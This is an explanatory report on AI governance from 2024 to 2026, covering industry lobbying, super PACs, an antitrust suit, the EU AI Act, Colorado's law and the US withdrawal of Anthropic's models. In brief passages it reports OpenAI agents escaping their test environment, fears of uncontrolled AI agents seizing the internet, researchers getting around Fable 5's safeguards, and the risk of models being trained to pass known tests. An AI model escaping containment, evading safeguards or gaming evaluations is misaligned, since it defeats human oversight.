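Most large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed California's SB 1047, which is some evidence against the claim that they want strict rules to keep out small competitors. The bill was not ideal for that purpose because it exempted cheaper models, but it would have raised the cost of entering the frontier market. The three companies argued that safety rules should come from the federal government, although Congress was not close to passing any.

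One sincere argument for a single national law is that a start-up would find fifty sets of state rules harder to follow than Google would. But someone who held this view would want Congress to write the national rules before it cancelled the state ones, or at least at the same time. The 2025 ban would have cancelled the state rules without replacing them. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly pressed for it, which is hard to explain as a wish for better safety rules. They may have believed that no rules were better than fifty sets, but that is still a preference for weak regulation.

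Anthropic is harder to classify. Before giving SB 1047 lukewarm support, it asked Wiener to drop a proposed new state agency and to stop the attorney general from suing over poor safety practices before any harm occurred. Wiener largely agreed. The changes lowered compliance costs for every developer the bill covered, including Anthropic, so they do not look like an attempt to burden rivals. Anthropic said that nobody yet knew enough to prescribe safety practices in detail, and that developers would do better to experiment and face liability for the results, but a company that simply wanted less supervision could have asked for the same changes.

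SB 53 was even less of a burden for Anthropic, which had been publishing its own safety policy since 2023. This resembles the tactic the former congressional staffer described. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies, so the law gave Anthropic little advantage over them, and the strictest duties didn't apply to small developers. Anthropic may have wanted its own practices written into law because it thought they were good, and we can't tell from its endorsement whether it also hoped to benefit.

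### David Sacks's accusation

In October 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of increasingly powerful AI systems. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

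A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply. He wrote that the company preferred a federal standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress had not produced one. He pointed out that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

The exemption answers the charge about start-ups well. A company that wanted to use SB 53 against small competitors would have asked for a much lower threshold. The argument about customers is weaker, because a start-up that buys Anthropic's models is not competing with Anthropic. Anthropic could want thousands of firms to build products on Claude and still want very few to train their own models.

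Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's role. Advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047, and Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024 without any campaign by Anthropic. State legislators had many other reasons to act, including deepfakes and chatbots that talk to children.

A company can still benefit from frightening people. A bank that hears about dangerous AI may prefer to buy from the developer best known for caution. Anthropic has also supported tight controls on the export of advanced chips to China, where its cheapest competitors are based. Either fear that the Chinese government would misuse AI or a desire for fewer competitors could explain that support.

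Wei and colleagues note that accusations of capture can be self-interested as well. Sacks, for example, co-founded a venture-capital firm that invests in start-ups. President Trump later gave a very different account of the companies' interests from Sacks's. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Trump asked why AI leaders would want regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If strong rules would bankrupt the leading companies, those companies cannot be seeking them for protection.

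### Lobbyists and campaign money

Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and 85% of them worked for industry. In Brussels, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered in 2023 were with industry. According to federal filings, OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic spent $280,000, $720,000 and about $3 million in the same years. Meta spent more than $26 million in 2025, though its lobbying covered many subjects besides AI.

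These totals combine lobbying for and against rules. Campaign spending is a clearer sign of which side donors favour, because they choose candidates whose views they know. Most of this campaign money has gone through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. By June 2026 it had received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, and $100 million from sources tied to Andreessen Horowitz, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). OpenAI says it is independent of the network, though the company's head of global policy reportedly helped plan it. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against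 Progressives* reports that the Brockmans also gave $25 million to President Trump's super PAC.

Public First, the rival network, supports stronger safeguards. Its main group had raised $80 million by September 2026, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*). Anthropic gave millions on the condition that the group not spend the money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The condition may make little practical difference, because the group could pay its staff with Anthropic's money and spend more of its other donations on advertisements. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money.

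Meta has concentrated on the states. It announced $65 million for two committees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that one of the committees' aims is to resist state regulation of AI.

Voters cannot always see who is paying. Public First has received millions from undisclosed donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke disclosure rules. Many of the advertisements on both sides do not mention AI.

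By late June, committees that wanted stricter AI rules had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million by their opponents, according to figures in Fortune (2026).

The biggest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Leading the Future said in its first advertisement that the bill would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* notes that the bill, as the legislature passed it, applied only to AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue, so concern for small start-ups does not explain the campaign against Bores very well. The campaign might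 instead reflect a sincere wish for a single national law, or a wish to scare other state legislators away from regulating AI.

Anthropic's allies opposed some candidates who wanted stricter regulation. During the Illinois primaries in March, committees on both sides opposed progressives who wanted fairly heavy rules for technology companies and higher taxes on the rich, according to AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026). A donor who cared only about catastrophic risk might have had no interest in those candidates' other policies, but a company that wanted rules it could easily live with would also have opposed them.

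### The 2026 midterms

Leading the Future spent millions to defeat Bores, but he lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and supported regulation. The network's riskier choices in November were even less successful. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Republicans the network backed in close House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost.

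Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Brockman had backed out of giving the network another $25 million, according to a *New York Times* report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

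Public First's record was mixed too. Several Republicans it supported lost, while its Democrats did better. It gave $3 million to a committee backing Wiener for Congress, and he was ahead when UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* appeared. The money for Wiener and Bores fits what Anthropic says about itself, since anyone who sincerely wanted safety laws would help the people who write them. But it could also reflect self-interest, because both men's bills required much that Anthropic was already doing.

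It is hard to tell from the results how much influence the money bought. Democrats did well across the country, and many voters were angry about data centres, so Graham might have lost whatever anyone spent. The wins are also weak evidence, because Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. The candidates it helped there, and in the primaries, will now vote on AI laws in Congress. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that each network had backed candidates in primaries who went on to win.

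A campaign fund can also influence legislators who never face its advertisements. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told *WIRED* that Leading the Future wanted to frighten lawmakers out of taking up AI safety. Election results would not show whether a legislator had dropped a bill for this reason. But the threat did not deter Manny Rutinel, who made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign in Colorado and won a seat in the House.

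### The antitrust suit

Safety measures that the labs discuss among themselves raise a different worry about competition. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that he feared large numbers of AI agents outside human control might seize the internet, possibly within six months. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals that day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California.

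The plaintiffs argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, which gives subscribers less for their money. They also cite "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement by employees, as an early sign of coordination. They object to rivals deciding together to slow down without the government's involvement. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

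To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Competitors who say similar things in public have not necessarily agreed to anything, and American law generally protects companies that petition the government together. That protection should cover most of "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government for help. But good intentions would not excuse a real agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, even though the society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. In mid-November the judge refused SpaceXAI's request to separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

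Amodei published his proposal and asked the government to mediate, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Companies conspiring against their customers would normally keep quiet, so this looks more like sincere concern than a secret cartel. But a company could also want a waiver as legal cover for an agreement that protected its lead, and each lab would save a great deal of money if its rivals stopped racing to buy chips. Altman said the companies did not need to wait for an exemption. Someone could say this because they were in a hurry to prevent a disaster or because they preferred to keep the government out of the discussions.

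The terms of an agreement would be better evidence of the companies' motives than the reasons they gave for it. Companies that wanted safety should be willing to accept outside inspectors, set a condition for ending the slowdown, and let a new competitor join on the same terms. An agreement that also covered prices or customers, or that let only the current leaders train large models, would be much harder to defend. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has said there is "no world" in which he would grant the exemption, because he thinks the companies could use it to collude.

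### What an employee's signature proves

More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz believes they were being candid, and takes their signatures as proof that many people inside the labs expect AI research to speed up soon and are terrified of what may follow. Some of their comments are blunt, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI writing on the statement's website that the world was "locked in a deadly race".

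Many of these people own shares in their employers, so a cynic might suspect their motives. Claiming that a company is close to automating AI research may attract investors, and a slowdown could preserve the leading company's advantage. Altman, who did not sign, seemed aware of this suspicion. He said in an interview that any slowdown must not feel like "regulatory capture" or "collusion", according to AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026).

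The list of signatories is consistent with both sincere concern and self-interest. The chief scientists of Meta's AI division and of Thinking Machines signed, and both companies trail the leaders. Their signatures suggest sincerity if a slowdown would lock in the labs' current ranking, but their companies would benefit if it held back only the most advanced models and gave everyone else time to catch up. Anthropic's staff signed at a higher rate than OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's, which may be because worried people choose to work there or because its employees benefit most from a reputation for caution.

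Signing also required little of the AI companies. "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic themselves endorsed, asks only for tools. The economists' statement "We Must Act Now" names no policy, so the executives from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic who signed it did not commit their companies to anything.

A signature is better evidence of sincerity when it puts the signer in conflict with an employer. In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. Earlier that year Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to give up his right to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. He probably meant what he said, since it is hard to see what else would have been worth the risk.

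People can sincerely support a rule that happens to protect their employer. If a government builds the tools the July signatories want, the signatories' motives will matter less than whether the government caps every large developer equally or lets the current leaders keep their lead.

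## What happened where governments legislated early and where they waited?

The European Union and the US state of Colorado passed broad AI laws in 2024. The US federal government passed none, and President Trump took office in 2025 promising not to interfere with the industry. By December 2026, the EU had postponed the most demanding part of its law, and Colorado had replaced its law before it took effect. The Trump administration still had no AI statute, but it had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models and had delayed the general release of OpenAI's.

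### The EU's AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft borrowed from product-safety law and sorted AI systems by use. It would have banned a few practices, such as "social scoring" of citizens by governments, and required that people be told when they were talking to a chatbot. The strictest rules applied to "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending, school exams and policing. A company selling hiring software would have had to manage the software's risks, check its training data for bias, keep records and let a person overrule it. Most other software would have faced no new duties.

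This approach suits a product with one purpose, but GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before, could write a poem or rank job applicants. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models. National governments began working on such rules in late 2021 and agreed on their version of the act on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT appeared. The European Parliament added its own rules for these models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for leaving the models to codes of conduct, but negotiators settled on binding rules a few weeks later. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model passes the threshold of 10^25 operations, its developer normally also has to test it for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the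 law firm Cooley, and its duties have started in stages since then.

Critics can fairly cite the 2021 draft as a law written too early, because it missed what became the most important kind of AI. But GPT-3 was already on sale, so the drafters overlooked an existing product as well as failing to predict later ones. The EU took three years to pass the act, which gave legislators time to fill the gap before it became law. The list of high-risk uses has aged better than the rest of the draft, because an employer that wrongly rejects qualified women does the same harm whichever kind of model it uses.

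### Missing standards and the Digital Omnibus

The act states its high-risk duties in general terms. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. European standards bodies were supposed to supply the detail, and a company that followed their standards could presume it was obeying the law. The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but the bodies missed that date. A maker of hiring software therefore had a legal deadline of 2 August 2026 but no agreed standards to follow.

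In November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm CMS explains in *Digital omnibus on AI* that the proposal made the start of the high-risk duties depend on the missing standards. The duties would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or equivalent guidance existed, or 12 months after for AI inside products such as medical devices, with a latest possible start date for each group. Legislators dropped the link to standards and kept only the final dates. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives these as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the duties will apply on those dates even if the standards are not ready.

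The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline it postponed. Companies that had prepared on time had already spent money that others saved by betting on a delay. Companies therefore have less reason to take the new 2027 deadline seriously.

The amendments also fixed some problems with the act. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they give companies a wider legal basis for using personal data to check their systems for bias, which privacy law had made difficult. They also add new prohibitions and give the AI Office, the Commission's unit for overseeing the act, a larger role in enforcement. National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the changes for a general pause, and much of the act does apply.

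| Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | In force since February 2025, with new prohibitions added in 2026 |
| Documentation and a summary of training data for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 for new models; developers of older models have until August 2027 |
| Risk testing and incident reports for the most capable models | Same dates; the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
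| Telling people that they are talking to a machine, and labelling deepfakes | In force since August 2026, with extra time for existing systems to add watermarks |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices | Start on 2 August 2028 |

Legislators added the rules for frontier models late, but those rules took effect more than two years before the high-risk rules that the Commission had drafted in 2021. The frontier rules cover a few companies that have the resources to work out compliance for themselves, while most of the thousands of businesses covered by the high-risk rules need guidance on how to comply.

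### Colorado's law that never took effect

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024, but told legislators he had reservations and wanted them to improve it before it took effect. Like the high-risk part of the European act, it covered AI systems used in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Companies that built or used these systems would have had to assess their effects every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

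The law was originally due to start in February 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Legislators tried and failed to amend it in spring 2025, then in August postponed it to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI then challenged it in federal court. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, companies have no duties under either version. xAI's lawsuit could still delay the replacement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

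The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the yearly assessments. Companies will still have to keep records and tell people when automated tools help make important decisions about them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

Critics of Colorado's law can point out that even the governor who signed it thought it needed work. But the state corrected its mistake before anyone had to comply, largely because legislators had allowed almost two years between the signing and the date the law took effect. This is close to Collingridge's advice to choose decisions that are easy to correct. During the delay, however, people whom an algorithm wrongly turned down for a job or a loan did not have the new protection, although older laws against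 discrimination still applied to them.

### What did the early laws cost?

Companies paid some lawyers' fees and did some preparation for Colorado's first law, but nobody paid a penalty under it. Many technology companies said the law would drive businesses out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Nobody can now check that forecast, because the law never applied.

Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of the EU's AI Act on investment, new companies or product launches. This would be difficult because the high-risk duties have not started, so any effect so far comes from companies and investors anticipating them. ChatGPT also set off a worldwide rush of investment while legislators were still negotiating. American companies make a poor comparison group because the act binds those that sell in Europe, a problem that research on the GDPR also faced. It might be better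 to compare European start-ups in high-risk fields, such as hiring, with those in fields that the act hardly affects.

The closest thing to evidence is what companies said they would do. In a 2022 survey of 113 European start-ups by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the technology, 16% said they were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU because of the EU's proposed AI Act. The start-ups were responding to a draft, and pessimistic answers might have helped to soften it.

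Europeans have also had to wait for some AI products, but mostly because of other laws. In 2024 Apple held back its AI features in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act. The same year, Meta said it would not release a new open-weight model there, complaining mainly about how privacy law applied to training data. Neither company was waiting for AI Act duties to take effect. Some of these delays may still count against Europe's approach as a whole, because a company that launches a product there has to obey all the laws.

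Europe already lacked large technology companies before the AI Act. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that close to 30% of the start-ups worth over $1 billion that Europeans founded between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. The European Commission did not propose the act until 2021. Draghi blamed a shortage of venture capital and a market still divided by national rules, though he also criticised the burden of EU technology law. Differences between Paris and San Francisco in 2026 reflect all of these factors, and the AI Act could have worsened Europe's existing disadvantage without being its main cause.

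According to research on the GDPR, investment in young European companies fell after that law took effect, which gives some reason to expect that the AI Act has also reduced investment. If so, most of the damage would come from the years when companies knew that high-risk duties were coming but not how to meet them. The Omnibus has extended that period by 16 months for stand-alone systems.

### The case for having acted

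The EU's supporters can point out that the AI Act put binding safety duties on frontier developers in August 2025, when no other major Western jurisdiction had done so. President Trump had revoked the US reporting requirement, Canada's AI bill had lapsed in Parliament, and the British government had not introduced the AI bill it had promised. California enacted a law on frontier models a month later.

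The EU also published a code of practice that shows developers how to comply. In a policy paper, OpenAI lists American companies' signing of the code among the building blocks of a safety system for frontier models. Meta refused to sign and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety, but the legal duties still apply to both. Developers usually sell much the same model everywhere, so a test they run for European officials may also protect people in other countries.

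The code may have changed the behaviour of the best-known developers only a little, because they were already doing much of what it requires. A legal duty matters more when competition gives a company a reason to skip a test, and competition was intense in 2026. The act did not stop OpenAI's agents from escaping their test environment that July. It mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and applies less clearly to what they do with a model beforehand.

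### Voluntary review in Washington

The United States waited instead. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the result is a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. Conner makes this argument in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, and at length in the think tank's article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing system, but argues that together they do, because the president now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

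The steps began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting AI models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. In May, Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order hours before the ceremony because he feared the order would slow American companies in their race with China. He signed a version of it on 2 June.

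*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking skills and design a voluntary framework for early government access to some models. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom developers and officials would choose together. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because that period comes before the first limited release.

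The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or "preclearance" requirement. That sentence gave companies little protection, because it applies only to the powers in that section. A later clause adds that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it, to defend their own software. Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told senior officials that his company's researchers had got around Fable's safeguards, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (2026). Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and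 supplies it with computing power.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that it had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as a company-specific order to get a licence before exporting something. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation requires. American officials had used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

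It is doubtful whether export law covers this. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's authority over a model's weights plausible, since weights are technology that someone could send abroad. But Fable's weights stayed on the company's servers, and foreign customers only sent the model questions and read its answers. Export controls have not traditionally covered such remote use of software. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not go far enough. Anthropic complied, and the government lifted the order before any court ruled on it.

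The two sides disagreed about the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the method revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that recalling every developer's models on the same grounds would stop nearly all new releases. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that, in later tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model tested could show how to exploit the one flaw for which Fable had done so. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders had already made a similar point in an open letter.

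Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, and admitted that it also blocks programmers' harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

The return came with conditions. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The two sides negotiated the agreement in private, so another developer cannot tell from it what the government will ask next time.

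### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Next, in late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI began with a limited preview on 26 June. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch, and OpenAI scheduled it for the next day.

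Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its case voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. Conner doubts that a company could freely refuse two weeks after watching the government switch off a competitor's product. OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate, since it was already showing its plans to officials. But it wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them.

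Some conservatives agree with Conner's description. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order was a compulsory approval system from the start, whatever its wording. The two events fit this view, but neither proves that the government would block a developer just for declining to take part, because no frontier developer is known to have declined.

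### A framework that nobody outside can read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the start of August and kept it secret. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for it under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records and would release none, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One record is a seven-page document dated 31 July called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

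In June officials had also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models, to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials saw this as a struggle over who would control testing. Altman has since said that OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive". Outsiders cannot verify this because neither side has to publish the results or even say that a review took place (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

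A White House spokesperson defended the secrecy by saying that the government need not broadcast everything that is unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework to hide corruption*. Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But that does not explain hiding which models need a test, how long testing takes or who the trusted partners are. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long listed the encryption strength that triggers a review, while officials kept their own methods classified. She accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but wants published thresholds, time limits and someone accountable for the decisions.

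### Old law after the fact

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shows a more orderly way of waiting. A law decades older than AI lets the agency act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had ordered Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over information as part of an investigation that began that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

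McAfee and Cochrane prefer this kind of downstream response. Congress did not have to define AI, and the agency can examine what companies did instead of predicting what they might do. A company that promises customers careful testing and then skips it may have deceived them, whatever technology it sells.

But the law fits some of the harms poorly. When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, the victim may never have read the developer's promises, let alone relied on them. The FTC would then have to argue that the developer's conduct was unfair, which requires proof of substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits to others. This kind of response can also be burdensome. According to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant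 costs and force changes in how it designs models. Neither company had a rule beforehand that specified how much testing is enough.

### The administration's reasons

David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards. He said the administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order when Amodei refused. A senior official told Politico that "export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours," according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

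An official also told Axios that the government left other models alone because none of them matched Mythos. This is a better argument than the one based on the flaws that Amazon found. Someone who gets past a weak model's safeguards gains access only to a weak model, but Fable shared its underlying model with Mythos, the best hacking tool in the world. Officials had just learned that one safeguard could fail and did not know whether others would, and Congress had given them no better way to prevent a cyberattack.

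The argument justifies a short suspension more easily than it justifies giving 90 minutes' notice or shutting out the foreign engineers who might have helped repair the safeguard. R Street Institute replies that the same method worked on GPT-5.5, on which the government imposed no controls. Many people also suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had earlier declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection. The government published neither the order nor its evidence, so the public cannot check whether he is right, and the administration cannot show that it acted for good reasons, if it did.

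### The two paths compared

| | European Union | Colorado | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Published duties, but legislators moved a major deadline six days before it arrived | Start date moved once, then a new law | No published criteria; one company had 90 minutes |
| Openness | Anyone can read the law and the code of practice | Anyone can read both laws | The framework and the order to Anthropic are secret |
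| Speed | More than six and a half years from proposal to the main high-risk duties | More than two and a half years from the first signature to the first duties | About a day from Amazon's warning to the order |
| Room for favouritism | The same written duties for every developer of a comparable model | The attorney general alone chooses whom to pursue | Officials decide model by model and help to choose who gets early access |

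The American government's one clear advantage is speed, which matters most for the harms that worry officials most. But comparing it with the EU's legislative timetable is slightly unfair, because an existing law can also support a quick decision. The AI Act lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk. A company can read the conditions in advance, argue its case and go to court. No one knows yet whether the Commission could use this power in a day.

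Favouritism is harder to judge, because nobody outside the government and the companies would know about it. Conner gives the hypothetical example of an administration that lets the Republican Party's national committee use a new model before an election but refuses the Democratic Party's committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. Under a published rule, a rival that had to wait longer could at least show that it had met the same conditions.

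The secrecy may also make the government less informed. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that developers might now tell officials less about their models. A company that reports a weakness helps the public but could lose its main product the same day. Clear rules about what happens after a report would reduce that fear.

### Did waiting keep regulation light?

Most American companies, such as a start-up that uses a model to sort job applications, have no federal AI paperwork. Axios' *AI+ Government* notes that the White House still opposes AI regulation in principle. For the few companies at the frontier, the newsletter describes a "shadow AI policy", in which officials intervene case by case without clear rules. President Biden's reporting rule had not let officials switch off a product, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies*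 (2026) reports that by the end of June some people in the industry were longing for something like his approach.

Opponents of early rules can cite these events as support. Cochrane predicted that officials with power over AI models would abuse it, and many critics of the June order think officials did. On this view, Congress should take that power away instead of making it permanent with a licensing law.

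But the power came from export legislation that Congress passed in 2018, mainly with other technologies in mind, rather than from an AI law, and no president is likely to give it up. As long as it exists, frontier models will face either limits that Congress writes into law or limits that officials improvise. Rozenshtein, the Atlantic Council and Anthropic all want legislation for this reason. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and open process.

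A statute would not stop an administration from also using export law, as the administration did ten days after signing the June order, which disclaimed licensing. But a company can ask a judge to enforce a statute, whereas the June order expressly ruled out judicial enforcement. Congress could also have written a statute in 2025, before any model had caused alarm, when officials had months rather than hours to argue about the criteria.

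## Can governments steer AI towards helping workers?

Most of the laws and orders of the past two years control how companies release and use AI. "We Must Act Now" argues that governments should also influence which kinds of AI companies build, so that the technology helps workers instead of replacing them. McAfee and Cochrane criticize this as dirigisme, or state direction of the economy. Supporters answer that governments already push AI in one direction through taxes and research budgets, and could choose a better one.

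### Complementing and replacing workers

A technology replaces labour when it does a task that a person used to do, and complements labour when it makes a person's work more valuable. A program that answers customers' calls replaces call-centre staff, while one that shows new staff how experienced colleagues handled similar complaints complements them. The same invention can do both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research on freelancers in which demand for writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, but demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

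Automating a task does not always reduce the number of jobs. Suppose an agency's ten translators handle 1,000 pages a week, and a new tool doubles what each can do. The agency will need seven or eight translators if lower prices raise orders to 1,500 pages, and fifteen if they raise orders to 3,000. Cash machines had a somewhat similar effect. Each bank branch needed fewer tellers and so cost less to run, which led banks to open more branches. The number of American tellers held up for decades and fell only after customers began banking on their phones.

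Nobody can therefore tell from a tool alone whether it will help workers, because that also depends on how employers use it and how much more their customers buy.

### The case for steering

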